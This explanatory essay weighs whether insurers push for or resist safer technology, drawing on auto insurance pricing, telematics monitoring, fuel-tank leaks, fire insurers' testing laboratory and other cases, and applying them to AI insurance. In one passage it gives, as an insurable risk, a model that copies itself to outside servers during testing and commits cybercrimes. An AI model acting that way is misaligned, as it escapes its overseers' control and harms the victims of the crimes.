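# Do Insurers Push for Safer Technology or Resist It? The Auto Safety Record and What It Implies for AI

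## How insurers earn money from risk

Insurance is a contract in which a company takes on a customer's risk of financial loss in exchange for a fixed payment. The company pays when houses burn or cars crash, so it has a reason to want fewer fires and crashes. But it also sells protection against these losses, and people would buy less of it if fires and crashes were rare. Scholars of law and economics disagree about which motive is stronger, and the history of car safety in the United States, from driver education to self-driving cars, offers evidence for both sides. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because some of these scholars hope that insurers will press AI companies to build safer systems. Both motives come from the way insurers set their prices.

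### Premiums, claims and loading

An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its cost. The Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, gives the example of a house with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. Nobody can predict whether a particular house will burn, but a company that insures a million such houses can forecast its total claims fairly well. Most owners dislike risk enough to pay somewhat more than $1,000 a year for insurance, and insurers earn their money from the difference.

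The price of a policy is called the premium. In *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices), Werner and Modlin (2016) write the premium as the sum of claims, the cost of handling claims, other expenses and profit. Regulators usually count handling costs with the claims, and the rest of the premium, which covers other expenses and profit, is called the loading. Unlike a car maker, which knows roughly what a car cost to build before selling it, an insurer learns the cost of a policy only after selling it. Actuaries therefore estimate next year's claims from those of past years and adjust for whatever has changed.

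Insurers also earn money by investing premiums until claims fall due. According to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, the companies that insure cars, homes and businesses earned $68.7 billion on their policies in 2025 and $88.9 billion in net investment income. In 2022 and 2023 they lost money on their policies but stayed profitable because of their investments.

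A car owner usually buys two sorts of cover in one policy. First-party cover pays for the owner's own losses, such as a dented door, and liability cover pays what the owner owes to people he or she harms. Either can produce moral hazard, the tendency of insured people or firms to take less care because someone else pays for the loss. Drivers' fear of being hurt themselves limits the effect. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects moral hazard to be greater under liability cover because the harm falls on someone else. Insurers respond to moral hazard by making customers pay the first part of each loss, charging risky customers more, and attaching conditions to the cover.

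American insurers cannot always charge what they like, because states regulate their prices. New York's law, *Standards for rates* (New York State Senate), bars rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and requires the regulator to consider investment income when judging them. The NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) lists each state's procedures, which differ. California requires approval before a new car insurance rate takes effect. Florida lets insurers file either 60 days before a new rate takes effect or within 30 days after they start charging it.

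### A safety device and one million cars

Suppose insurers cover one million cars, each with expected claims of $700 a year, and the loading is 30% of the premium, with 25% for expenses and 5% for profit. Claims make up the other 70%, so the premium is $700 ÷ 0.70 = $1,000, and insurers together earn $50 million a year. The expense and claims shares are close to the NAIC's 2025 figures for all types of insurance, which are 25.8% of premiums for expenses and 66.5% for claims, including handling. The 5% profit share works better as a stand-in for policy profit and investment income together, because profit on the policies alone averaged less than 1% of premiums from 2016 to 2025.

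Now a device, say automatic braking, cuts claims by 20%, to $560 a car, and prices take a year to catch up.

| | Before the device | Year in which prices lag | After prices adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium per car | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 |
| Expected claims per car | $700 | $560 | $560 |
| Expenses per car | $250 | $250 | $200 |
| Profit per car | $50 | $190 | $40 |
| Profit on one million cars | $50 million | $190 million | $40 million |

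In the lag year insurers make $140 million more than they used to. After that the premium falls to $560 ÷ 0.70 = $800, and they permanently make $10 million a year less than they used to. Companies discount future money because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. A permanent loss of $10 million a year is equivalent to losing $10 million divided by the discount rate today, or $100 million at 10% and $200 million at 5%. The device therefore leaves insurers $40 million better off at a 10% rate and $60 million worse off at 5%.

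The size of the safety improvement doesn't affect whether the insurer gains or loses overall, because a device twice as good doubles both the one-off gain and the lasting loss. The insurer comes out ahead, approximately, if the price lag in years multiplied by the discount rate exceeds the profit share divided by the claims share, here 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or about 7%. At a discount rate of 5%, prices must lag by about 17 months for the insurer to gain, and at 10%, by just under nine months.

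Lags of that length do occur. Policies run for months before they renew, actuaries wait for claims data, and regulators take time to approve rates. The Insurance Research Council, an industry-funded body, found that the average wait between a request for a new car insurance rate and its approval had grown by 40%. Private car insurers lost money on their policies for three years running, then made a profit in 2024 and 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported by Reinsurance News. Approved rates still rose by 9.7% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025 (Insurance Journal, *US Personal Lines Insurers Ask for Less Rate After Period of Catch-Up*, 2026), and by then the profit on car policies had reached $28.9 billion (Claims Journal, *US P/C Industry Books Best Result in a Decade*, 2026). Woleben and Zawacki (2026), analysts at S&P Global, attribute part of the 2025 result to earlier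 increases that were still feeding into premiums. In this period, prices were mostly catching up with rising costs. When costs fall, an insurer has less reason to hurry to the regulator, so the lag could well be longer.

Insurers may not keep what they gain in the meantime, because competitors undercut them and some insurers return money to customers. State Farm, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), declared a $5 billion dividend to its car insurance customers in February 2026. Florida requires a car insurer to pay refunds when its gain on policies over three years exceeds the profit it anticipated by more than 5% of premiums (*Infinity Auto Agrees to Refund $46M in Excess Profits to Florida Policyholders*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Progressive refunded about $950 million under this rule in 2025, and *Florida drivers with 3 auto insurers to get holiday refund checks* (Gay, 2026)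 puts the refunds for 2026 at more than $168 million. In the worked example, the rule would recover only about $10 million of the one-year windfall. If prices lagged for a second year, it would recover $130 million as soon as that year closed.

### Where the example could go wrong

The arithmetic assumes that expenses shrink along with premiums, but only some do. Agents' commissions are usually a percentage of the premium, as Werner and Modlin note, and so are premium taxes, which the actuarial paper *Underwriting Profit Models* separates from costs that do not change with the price. Head-office upkeep is one of those fixed costs. If all $250 of expenses stayed the same and insurers could pass them on, the new premium would be about $853 and the lasting loss about $7.4 million a year, worth $74 million at 10% and $147 million at 5%. Insurers who discount at 5% would then be close to indifferent.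 But if competition or a regulator pushed the price down to $800, each policy would lose $10, and the industry would have good reason to dislike the device.

It also assumes that the number of policies stays at one million. Cheaper insurance may bring in drivers who went without, and 1.25 million policies earning $40 each would restore the old profit of $50 million. But safer cars may also persuade some owners to drop optional cover. If one policy in ten disappeared, profit would settle at $36 million. The lasting loss, discounted at 10%, would be $140 million, which would cancel the gain from the lag.

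The least realistic assumption is that every car gets the device at once, since new equipment spreads as people replace old cars. Suppose a tenth of the cars gain it each year. Each year's batch then brings insurers a gain of $14 million, followed by a lasting loss of $1 million a year, so the balance between gain and loss is the same as before. But actuaries can easily predict a slow decline in claims. Once they build it into next year's prices, the lag between claims and prices shrinks towards nothing, and the gain with it, while the lasting loss remains. Gradual adoption is therefore worse for the industry than a sudden improvement that nobody priced in.

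The $10 million may not matter to an insurer's owners at all. Legal Planet's *The Economics of Insurance in the Face of Climate Change* sets out the economist's argument that if companies can freely enter and leave a competitive market, prices track expected claims, expected profit is zero, and insurers do not care how much risk there is. On this view, the 5% is the normal return on the capital that insurers must hold. When the market shrinks, owners can take some of that capital out and earn the same return elsewhere, so they suffer no lasting loss. Managers whose pay or standing depends on the size of the company, and agents on commission, cannot move as easily. The piece also describes the opposite case, in which a regulator caps the premium and forbids insurers to leave the market, so every reduction in risk is pure gain to them.

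### One insurer against the industry

A single insurer can gain from the device even if the industry earns less. Suppose one company covers 100,000 of the one million cars and earns $5 million a year. If it recognises the device early and offers owners a discount, it wins customers from slower rivals. At $900 a car, it still makes $115 on each one, compared with $50 before the device. Rivals follow, and the price falls to $800. If the company has grown to 150,000 cars by then, it earns $6 million a year. The industry's total profit has fallen from $50 million to $40 million, and the other insurers' combined profit has fallen by $11 million.

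A company that kept charging $1,000 would do worse still, since owners with the device would leave. This pressure is central to the argument of Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors who think insurers can regulate risk better than governments. In an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that once a customer has paid the premium, every covered loss that does not happen adds to the insurer's profit. Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, accept that a single insurer gains in the short term from reducing its own customers' risk. They worry instead about the long-term interest of insurers as a group in keeping enough risk in the world to sustain demand, sometimes called the risk-preservation interest. Insurers have to act together to pursue it, for example by lobbying, because each of them alone does better by cutting its price.

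### Two kinds of safer AI

The example applies directly to AI that prevents accidents insurers already cover. Driving software is the clearest case, because insurers already collect a lot in auto premiums, they know what crashes cost, and fewer crashes eventually lead to smaller premiums.

Making AI systems safer can bring insurers new business when the systems' own failures are a new risk to insure. Trout gives as examples an AI coding agent whose bug shuts down a core technology platform, and a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Nobody has decades of claims data on such events, so insurers lack a reliable estimate of expected claims like the $700 in the earlier calculation. They also have little existing revenue to protect. Suppose an insurer can say only that a developer's expected claims are between $2 million and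 $20 million a year. With the same 30% loading, a cautious price is nearly $29 million, which a developer that believes the lower figure will refuse. Good evidence that expected claims are near $2 million brings the price below $3 million and makes a sale possible. Safety therefore creates business up to a point, though a system that nobody thought could fail would need no cover.

Some products reduce existing risks and create new ones. A self-driving car prevents the crashes that human drivers cause, but its software can fail in ways that no insurer has priced before.

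### Advocate, obstacle or bystander

To judge whether insurers help or hinder safer technology, Trout compares them with the amount of care that markets, liability law and self-interest would produce if nobody had insurance. Insurance raises harm through moral hazard and lowers it through insurers' own safety efforts. The net regulatory effect is the reduction in harm from those efforts minus the increase from moral hazard.

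On this measure, insurers are advocates when their prices, conditions, research or lobbying reduce harm below what it would be without insurance, or bring a safer technology into use sooner. They are obstacles when harm ends up higher or the technology arrives later, either because they opposed the technology or because their cover made customers careless and they did too little about it. They are bystanders when they make no appreciable difference.

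An insurer that campaigns for a safety device purely to cut its own claims is still an advocate for safety. But lower payouts don't prove that people are safer. Avraham and Porat distinguish loss reduction, which makes accidents rarer or less harmful, from loss shifting, which cuts what the insurer pays and leaves the harm unchanged. An insurer that wrongly denies a $10,000 claim saves as much as one that prevents a $10,000 crash, but only the second counts as an advocate. Positions may also differ within the industry, since a company can charge less to insure safer cars while its trade association lobbies against a rule that would require them.

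## The view that insurers push safety forward

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurance often improves safety, although economists have long treated it as a threat to safety because of moral hazard. In their law review article *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), they claim that insurers already do much of what people expect governments and courts to do, and sometimes do it better. Two sceptics, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, gave the name "regulation thesis" to the claim that insurance can leave harm lower than it would be if nobody had insurance.

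Much of the argument is that insurers know more about risk than regulators or courts do. Government inspectors see a small sample of what firms do, and nobody pays them by results. Courts know only what the parties to a lawsuit tell them. Insurers hold large records of past claims and lose money when they misjudge a risk. They can also be more specific than the law. A court may require a company to take "due care" without explaining in advance what that involves, while the company's liability insurer can tell it which machines to fit with guards.

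### Why an insurer would cut the risk it covers

The insurer keeps the money it saves on claims until premiums fall to match the lower risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue add a second motive, winning customers.

In theory, insurers press for precautions that reduce expected claims by more than they cost, and ignore the rest. If a precaution costs the customer $60 a year and cuts expected claims by $100, the insurer can require it and take $80 off the premium, which leaves each $20 better off. If the precaution cost $120, no premium cut could benefit both, and the insurer would have no reason to ask for it.

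Insurers also learn about drivers from who accepts monitoring in exchange for a discount. A careful driver has little to fear from a device that records her braking, while a reckless one will probably turn it down. An insurer can therefore profit from a discount that prevents no accidents, because the people who accept it were already cheaper to insure. Any study of insurers' safety programmes has to separate this selection effect from any reduction in accidents.

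### The tools

Insurers' most basic tool is the price. They learn about customers from application forms, health tests and site surveys, pool their claims data through industry bureaus, and charge more after a claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare the result to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. Customers can then decide for themselves whether a precaution is worth it. For instance, Ben-Shahar and Logue report that pollution insurers take up to 30% off the premium for firms that join private environmental schemes with stricter rules and on-site audits.

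An insurance discount can even pay people for protecting strangers. LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars, also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. The buyer gains nothing from that wider deterrence, but an insurer that covers many cars does, which gives it a reason to offer a discount. A Cato Institute article puts the usual discount at around 20%. The incentive is limited, however, because an insurer with a tenth of the local market gets only about a tenth of the benefit.

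Deductibles and copayments encourage more care than full cover would, because the customer pays part of each loss. But an uninsured person bears the whole loss, so on their own these tools can only restore care that people stopped taking because they were insured.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a risk, which forces a change when the law or a lender requires insurance. Or it can exclude a kind of loss from the policy. Environmental insurers usually exclude gradual pollution, which the polluter is likely to know about. If a customer lied on the application, the insurer can cancel the policy after a loss and pay nothing. Ben-Shahar and Logue think this power keeps applicants honest, though they accept that insurers may abuse it and that courts have to punish those who do.

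Coaching relies on the insurer knowing more about accidents than the customer does. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels. Workplace insurers advise employers on layout and training, and pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built.

Insurers also act together on safety codes, research and lobbying. They rate how strict each town's building code is and how well the town enforces it. These ratings can affect local premiums, which puts pressure on councils to do better. Insurers also pay for a laboratory that simulates hurricanes and for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars. They have lobbied for stricter laws, most famously on airbags.

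### Drivers who let their insurer watch

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied one of these tools at a major American car insurer. They followed more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug in a device that recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking for up to six months. Volunteers got an immediate discount, on average 4.6%. At renewal, the insurer adjusted their price again based on their score, for an average discount of about 7%.

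Jin and Vasserman measured the effect on driving by comparing the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, then subtracting the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Monitored drivers made 0.009 fewer claims per six months while the device was in, a drop of 23%. Because the device was in place for only 142 days on average, they estimate that a full six months would cut claims by about 30%. They counted only liability claims, where someone else was hurt or had property damaged, so drivers could not easily hide accidents.

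In the first six months, drivers who volunteered to be monitored made 0.014 fewer claims each than similar drivers who were not monitored. Better driving under monitoring explains 64% of that gap, and the other 36% exists because the volunteers were already safer drivers.

This is good evidence that an insurer can change behaviour, at least among people willing to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman warn that drivers who refused might have improved less. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and they estimate that the average driver would pay $93 to avoid it. Claims rose again once monitoring ended, so the lasting effect was more on prices than on driving. Because the study compares insured drivers only with each other, it shows that monitoring can reduce moral hazard, but not that monitored drivers take more care than they would with no insurance.

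### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground tanks at petrol stations corrode and leak into drinking water. In 1988 the US government issued rules requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for clean-up and damages, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, paid for mostly by a fuel tax. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 a tank, however old or rusty it was. Michigan's fund ran out of money and closed, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

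Private insurers did distinguish between tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that one insurer charged $1,850 a year to cover a single-walled tank in service for more than 35 years, ten times its lowest price for a new double-walled tank. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in a year by replacing them. In 1997, one of three insurers surveyed refused to cover bare steel tanks from 1975 with no rust protection.

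The study compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, a summary written for the Cato Institute, gives the yearly averages.

| Leaks per 100 stations a year | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

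Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade old tanks. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 stations in Michigan, and the gap with Indiana was even larger. Across about 26,000 stations, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, the saving is about $400 million.

About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open and leaked less. The other half came from the closure of especially leaky stations in Michigan, although the two states lost a similar share of their stations. Michigan began with older tanks, so the federal deadlines may have had more effect there. Its owners may also have reported fewer of their leaks after the change. The authors cannot rule this out but think it unlikely, because the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day.

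I would put more weight on this study than on the driving one, because the improvement lasted for years and the owners did not choose which system they were under.

Even so, the comparison group was covered by a fund that charged everyone the same and paid for nearly everything, which is close to the worst case for moral hazard. Station owners with no insurance might have been more careful than either group, or they might have gone bankrupt and left taxpayers to pay for cleaning up the leak.

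### Fire insurers and electricity

The best-known historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. Its authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), draws on the work of the historian Scott Knowles. In 1892, insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair because miles of electrical wiring ran close to flammable plaster and jute. Local insurers' associations brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked for fire insurers in Boston. His employers had already turned down his idea for a system to test electrical equipment. The insurers agreed to cover the fair, partly because of his inspections.

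In 1894 Merrill opened a testing bureau above a Chicago fire station, with money from fire insurers and some equipment manufacturers. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' trade association, soon began to contribute. About half of the products tested passed, and manufacturers paid for the tests regardless of the result. In 1917 the bureau became financially independent of the insurers and supported itself with those fees. By 1923 it was issuing 50 million safety labels a month, up from 50 million a year in 1915.

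Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, confirm this account and add the insurers' motive. American fire insurers lost nearly $80 million on their policies between 1860 and 1907, and the public was angry about high premiums. The National Board published a model building law in 1891 and an electrical code in 1897. After fires in Baltimore and Toronto in 1904, it spent $183,635 on a study of 55 large cities, and 43 of them had spent $5 million on fire defences within 18 months of its first report. Some would probably have spent the money anyway after two such fires.

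The two accounts differ on how much the insurers paid. Crawford and Goh describe the National Board as funding the laboratory at a large annual cost. Merrill credited insurers with contributing a quarter of a million dollars, but he complained that press notices about their large annual contributions would "not bear analysis". Manufacturers eventually took over funding the laboratory after insurers got it started.

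Fire insurers also had reason to care only about fire. According to the laboratory's history, its work and that of other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos saved people from fires but also caused fatal lung disease, which fire insurance did not cover.

### The case for AI

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist use Underwriters Laboratories and the IIHS as models for AI. They argue that insurers want businesses to adopt AI because it creates a new market for insurance, and want AI to be safe because insurers pay when it fails. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Kvist runs it, and Trout was consulting for it.

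Their main example is copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot AI tools against copyright claims, and OpenAI, Adobe and others soon made similar promises. Smaller companies could not do so credibly, so some bought insurance to back their promises. These companies need insurance to win large contracts, and they must adopt the safeguards insurers ask for to get it. The authors concede that nobody yet has risk models good enough to insure the most capable AI systems this way, and their company is trying to build them.

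Trout's longer paper is more cautious. He expects insurance to add little safety where a product harms its own buyers, because buyers already punish bad products. He sees more potential for insurance in rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, but thinks insurers will not do enough about them unless governments step in. The copyright example involves business customers protecting themselves, so it is weak evidence about these catastrophes, which worry him most.

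### Does competition reward the insurer that finds the savings?

Most of Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument depends on competition, and they describe many insurance markets as fiercely competitive on price. But an insurer that prevents accidents cheaply wins business only if customers notice its lower price and switch. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver in their study gave up $284 a year by not switching to a rival's better offer.

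Competition among insurers can also help careless customers avoid safety upgrades. In 1997, replacing a 1985 bare steel fuel tank system with a 1991 coated one cut the annual premium by $2,000 at one insurer but only $250 at another. An owner who did not want to upgrade could go to the second insurer. That insurer would lose money if it had underpriced old tanks, but it might not find out until after years of leaks.

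Passing savings on to buyers can also conflict with rewarding the insurer that found them. The car insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study kept its driving data to itself, so rivals could not see which customers had proved safe and offer them a lower price. In their model, if the insurer had to publish the data, it would gain less from monitoring and offer drivers less to take part. Fewer drivers would agree, and customers as a group would end up worse off. Safety knowledge that any rival can copy is even harder to profit from, which may be why fire insurers paid for Merrill's laboratory together.

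## The view that insurers profit from risk and protect it

Fire insurers paid for Merrill's laboratory together because they all wanted fewer fires. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, law professors at Tel Aviv University, think insurers also share an interest in keeping fires from becoming too rare. In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Avraham and Porat make the case in four steps:

1. Each insurer wants its own customers to cost it less while their policies run.
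2. Insurers as a group need risk, because nobody would buy fire insurance in a world without fires.
3. Insurers can act on this common interest, through lobbying and through the model laws that states copy.
4. Risk in society may therefore settle above the level that is best for everyone.

The best level of risk is the point at which another dollar spent on safety would prevent only a dollar of harm. It is above zero because precautions cost money. Avraham and Porat imagine a knob that sets the level of risk for all of society, and they think insurers would turn it a few notches too high. They decline to judge whether insurers do this intentionally, but they also write that insurers "act on and protect" their interest in risk. That claim needs evidence of how insurers behave.

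### Cheaper claims without fewer accidents

The first step can lead to either loss reduction or loss shifting. A smoke alarm reduces losses because it wakes the family earlier, so a fire that would have destroyed the house ruins only the kitchen.

Avraham and Porat illustrate loss shifting with dashboard cameras, an example they take from the legal scholars Yotam Kaplan and Yonathan Arbel. Insurers encourage drivers to install the cameras. After a crash, a driver who was not at fault hands over the footage, while one who was at fault can claim that the camera had failed. Either way, the driver's own insurer is more likely to avoid paying, but the damage is the same. Drivers who know this may take less care. However, footage from careful drivers also makes careless drivers pay for crashes they would otherwise have disputed, which weakens the example.

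Avraham and Porat have better evidence from medical malpractice. In 2003, Texas capped the damages that patients could recover for pain and other non-financial harm, a kind of law that insurers often lobby for. Malpractice insurers had been collecting $4.40 in premiums for every dollar they paid out. After the cap they collected $24.90, and hospitals made more avoidable errors. Zabinski and Black, who studied the change, say insurers support such laws because payouts fall sooner than premiums. Avraham and Porat suspect insurers also support them because more errors increase later demand for insurance. But the immediate gain is enough to explain the lobbying.

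### How much risk would suit insurers

Insurers need some risk, but how much they would choose, if they could, depends on what customers will pay. Suppose the owner of a house with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 fire would pay up to $300 a year above the expected loss to avoid the risk. In a standard approximation, this extra amount is proportional to the variance of the loss, which is p(1 − p)L² for a loss of size L that happens with probability p.

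| Yearly chance of fire | Expected loss | Extra the owner would pay | Highest premium the owner would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $500 | $151 | $651 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 |
| 2% | $2,000 | $594 | $2,594 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $7,576 | $57,576 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

If all insurers acted as one company and charged the highest premium owners would accept, they would earn the difference between that premium and the expected fire damage, less their expenses. If the chance of fire doubled from 1% to 2%, each owner would pay $1,294 more. Of that, $1,000 would cover the additional expected fire damage, and the other $294 would go to the insurers. Avraham and Porat fear this outcome, in which insurers gain from a change that leaves owners and insurers together worse off.

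The table also shows one of their limits. The extra amount falls to zero when a fire is certain, and real demand would collapse long before that. Avraham and Porat note that when risk is very high, some people go without insurance and others give up the risky activity, such as driving.

Avraham and Porat accept a second limit to their argument. Insurers fear extreme correlated losses, which strike many customers at once and can bankrupt the insurer. Avraham and Porat think this explains why pollution insurers press customers to be careful. But even this fear does not always move insurers to act. They cite a 2018 ranking of the world's 80 largest insurers on climate risk, in which 21 of the 24 American companies received the lowest grade.

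The argument depends heavily on market power. If insurers compete hard, premiums stay close to expected claims plus costs, so owners keep the $300 and insurers gain little lasting profit from a higher chance of fire. Insurers would also lose money at first, because claims would rise before premiums did. In the table, a united industry that took a year to raise its prices would lose $1,000 per house and then gain $294 a year, which is worthwhile if the discount rate is below about 29%. With the 5% profit share from the one-million-car example, doubling claims is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 7%.

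Avraham and David Gilo, a former head of Israel's antitrust authority, analyse this case formally in *Insurance Collusion, Imperfect Competition and Regulation when Insurers Increase Risk*. Avraham and Porat cite the paper as showing that insurers have reason to raise both the probability and the size of losses above the socially best levels. Gilo (2026), in his *Curriculum Vitae*, still listed it as a working paper four years after he began presenting it. He also listed a companion paper on how price regulation affects insurers that can influence risk.

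Avraham and Porat acknowledge that two earlier scholars described parts of the same problem. Kent Syverud argued in 1994 that liability insurance leads to more lawsuits and the threat of lawsuits sells insurance, so insurers need that threat to stay at a certain level. Jeroen Hinloopen argued in 2010 that insurers benefit from expensive repairs, because large bills justify higher premiums and persuade people to buy cover. He thought ordinary market reasoning produced this result, without collusion. The Dutch competition authority looked into his argument and found no breach of the law.

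Growth into new lines of business only partly weakens insurers' motive to protect old ones. Cyber insurance, which Avraham and Porat describe as a new line, was already a $3.15 billion market in the United States in 2019. But a company that earns unusually high profits on its old line would like to keep both, and some managers and agents cannot switch easily. Resistance is therefore most likely to come from people and companies that depend on the threatened line.

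### Can insurers act together?

Lobbying to keep a safety device off the market benefits every insurer, including those that contribute nothing, but each company still does better by departing from the others in its own pricing. A Cato Institute article on insurance markets describes constant pressure to price accurately, because companies that respond slowly accumulate too many underpriced customers and must change course or disappear. *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* (2026), which favours much stricter control of premiums, also treats ruinous competition as a continuing problem. Insurers under that much competitive pressure would struggle to maintain a secret agreement.

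Avraham and Porat reply that insurers have cooperated for most of their history. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, so the federal antitrust laws that came later did not apply to it. The Court changed its mind in 1944, after a large price-fixing conspiracy was exposed. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts insurers from most federal antitrust law unless they resort to boycotts, coercion or intimidation. Congress removed the exemption for health insurers in 2021.

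Avraham and Porat also distrust the NAIC. It writes model laws and encourages states to adopt them through an accreditation scheme. In the 1990s it suspended New York's accreditation when the state stalled. In the late twentieth century, insurers' fees made up about half its budget. Of the 271 state commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018, 38% later worked in the industry, and they had been laxer regulators than the rest.

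This is good evidence that insurers can cooperate and that regulators may be too close to them, but much weaker evidence that insurers cooperate to keep accidents frequent. The conspiracy exposed in 1944 was about prices. A later one, alleged in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), was about narrowing what policies covered, which is loss shifting. The accreditation scheme concerns how states supervise insurers' finances.

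Avraham and Porat want Congress to repeal what remains of the antitrust exemption. But their case about safety technology rests mostly on lobbying, and they concede that the Noerr-Pennington antitrust doctrine may protect some lobbying even without the exemption. So repeal would do more to stop insurers from fixing prices than from opposing a safety rule.

Insurers also don't all have the same incentives, since mutuals belong to their policyholders. If the house owners in the table also owned the insurer, doubling the fire risk would bring them $294 as owners and cost them $1,294 as customers. Avraham and Porat accept that mutuals are much more willing to promote prevention.

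Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the two sceptics who named the regulation thesis, have a simpler explanation for why insurers prevent so little harm, which Avraham and Porat summarise as moral hazard. They do not deny that insurers have a long-run interest in risk, and other scholars cite them for that point. But if insurance makes customers careless and monitoring them costs too much, harm can settle above the best level even if every insurer would prefer less of it, so a high level of risk does not by itself show that anyone wanted it.

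### Settling lawsuits to keep the law vague

Roy Baharad's 2025 University of Chicago dissertation, *Essays on the Economic Analysis of Liability Insurance*, extends the argument from physical danger to legal uncertainty. Baharad traces the idea that insurers have an interest in preserving risk to the law professor Gary Schwartz, who pointed out in 1990 that lower payouts lead to lower premium income later. Baharad adds that doctors and companies buy liability cover partly because they cannot know in advance what a court will count as negligent. Courts clarify the law by deciding cases, and a case that settles produces no decision. Insurers usually control whether to settle, so he argues that they sometimes settle to keep the law vague.

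Most scholars worry that insurers will refuse reasonable settlements. In Baharad's example, a plaintiff has an even chance of winning $2 million, and the defendant's policy pays at most $800,000. A trial would cost the insurer $400,000 on average and the defendant $600,000. The plaintiff offers to settle for $1 million, the average award, but the insurer gains nothing by paying more than $400,000. Almost every state therefore imposes a "duty to settle", which requires the insurer to decide as if it had to pay the whole award. Baharad thinks this duty can backfire by encouraging settlements in cases where a court ruling would have been useful to others.

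That insurers settle many cases is weak evidence that they want to preserve risk, because settling saves both sides the cost of a trial. Overpaying to settle would be stronger evidence. Suppose an insurer expects to lose $1 million at trial and spend $100,000 on lawyers, yet settles for $1.3 million. It may fear a precedent that would make its other customers liable too. But if the likely ruling would have favoured defendants, it would have reduced both future claims and demand for cover. Paying an extra $200,000 to avoid that ruling would be hard to explain except as a wish to preserve risk, though rivals would share the benefit without paying for it.

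### Kidnap insurance

Kidnap and ransom insurance covers ransoms, lost income and medical bills for wealthy people and frequent travellers. Avraham and Porat argue that it makes ransoms easier to collect, which encourages kidnapping and so increases insurance sales. This is an example of third-party moral hazard, in which insurance changes the behaviour of outsiders instead of customers. They make a similar argument about cyber policies that pay ransoms to hackers.

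Whether the cycle works as described depends on the size of the ransoms. Suppose that insurance raises the share of families who pay from 60% to 95%. Kidnappers then earn more per victim unless the average ransom falls by at least 37%. Insurers try to hold ransoms down. Many policies become void if the customer needlessly reveals them to the kidnappers, because kidnappers who knew about the insurance would ask for more. Anja Shortland, who has studied this market extensively, suggested in 2019 that insurers in effect run a cartel that stops ransoms from rising too high.

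Avraham and Porat conjecture that the same insurers also stop ransoms from falling too low, but they offer no direct evidence. The cooperation that Shortland describes makes kidnapping less profitable, so insurers would be unlikely to arrange it if they wanted more kidnapping.

They also ask why insurers negotiate instead of funding prevention or rescue missions, and why they pay when the US State Department warns that concessions endanger other people. Much of the answer is that the family bought the policy to get a relative back alive, and a failed rescue may kill the hostage. The danger from paying falls on future victims, who have no say in the negotiation. Some countries have banned the insurance for this reason. If these bans are justified, kidnap insurers are obstacles to safety even though they need not want anyone to be kidnapped.

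### Genetic testing

Mutations in the BRCA genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and a woman who learns she carries one can act before cancer develops. Avraham and Porat report that insurers questioned the usefulness of genetic tests in 2015 and limited doctors' ability to order them. Insurers had earlier fought the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a 2008 federal law that stops health insurers from demanding tests or using the results to decide whom to cover. Avraham and Porat see both the limits on testing and the opposition to the law as attempts to hinder a technology that reduces risk.

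Adverse selection is the rival explanation. It occurs when people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance and the insurer cannot tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose an insurer covers 100 people, of whom ten will cost $10,000 each and the rest $1,000 each. The average cost is $1,900. If half the low-risk people learn that they are low-risk and leave, the average for those who remain rises to about $2,640, which drives out more of them in what insurers call a death spiral.

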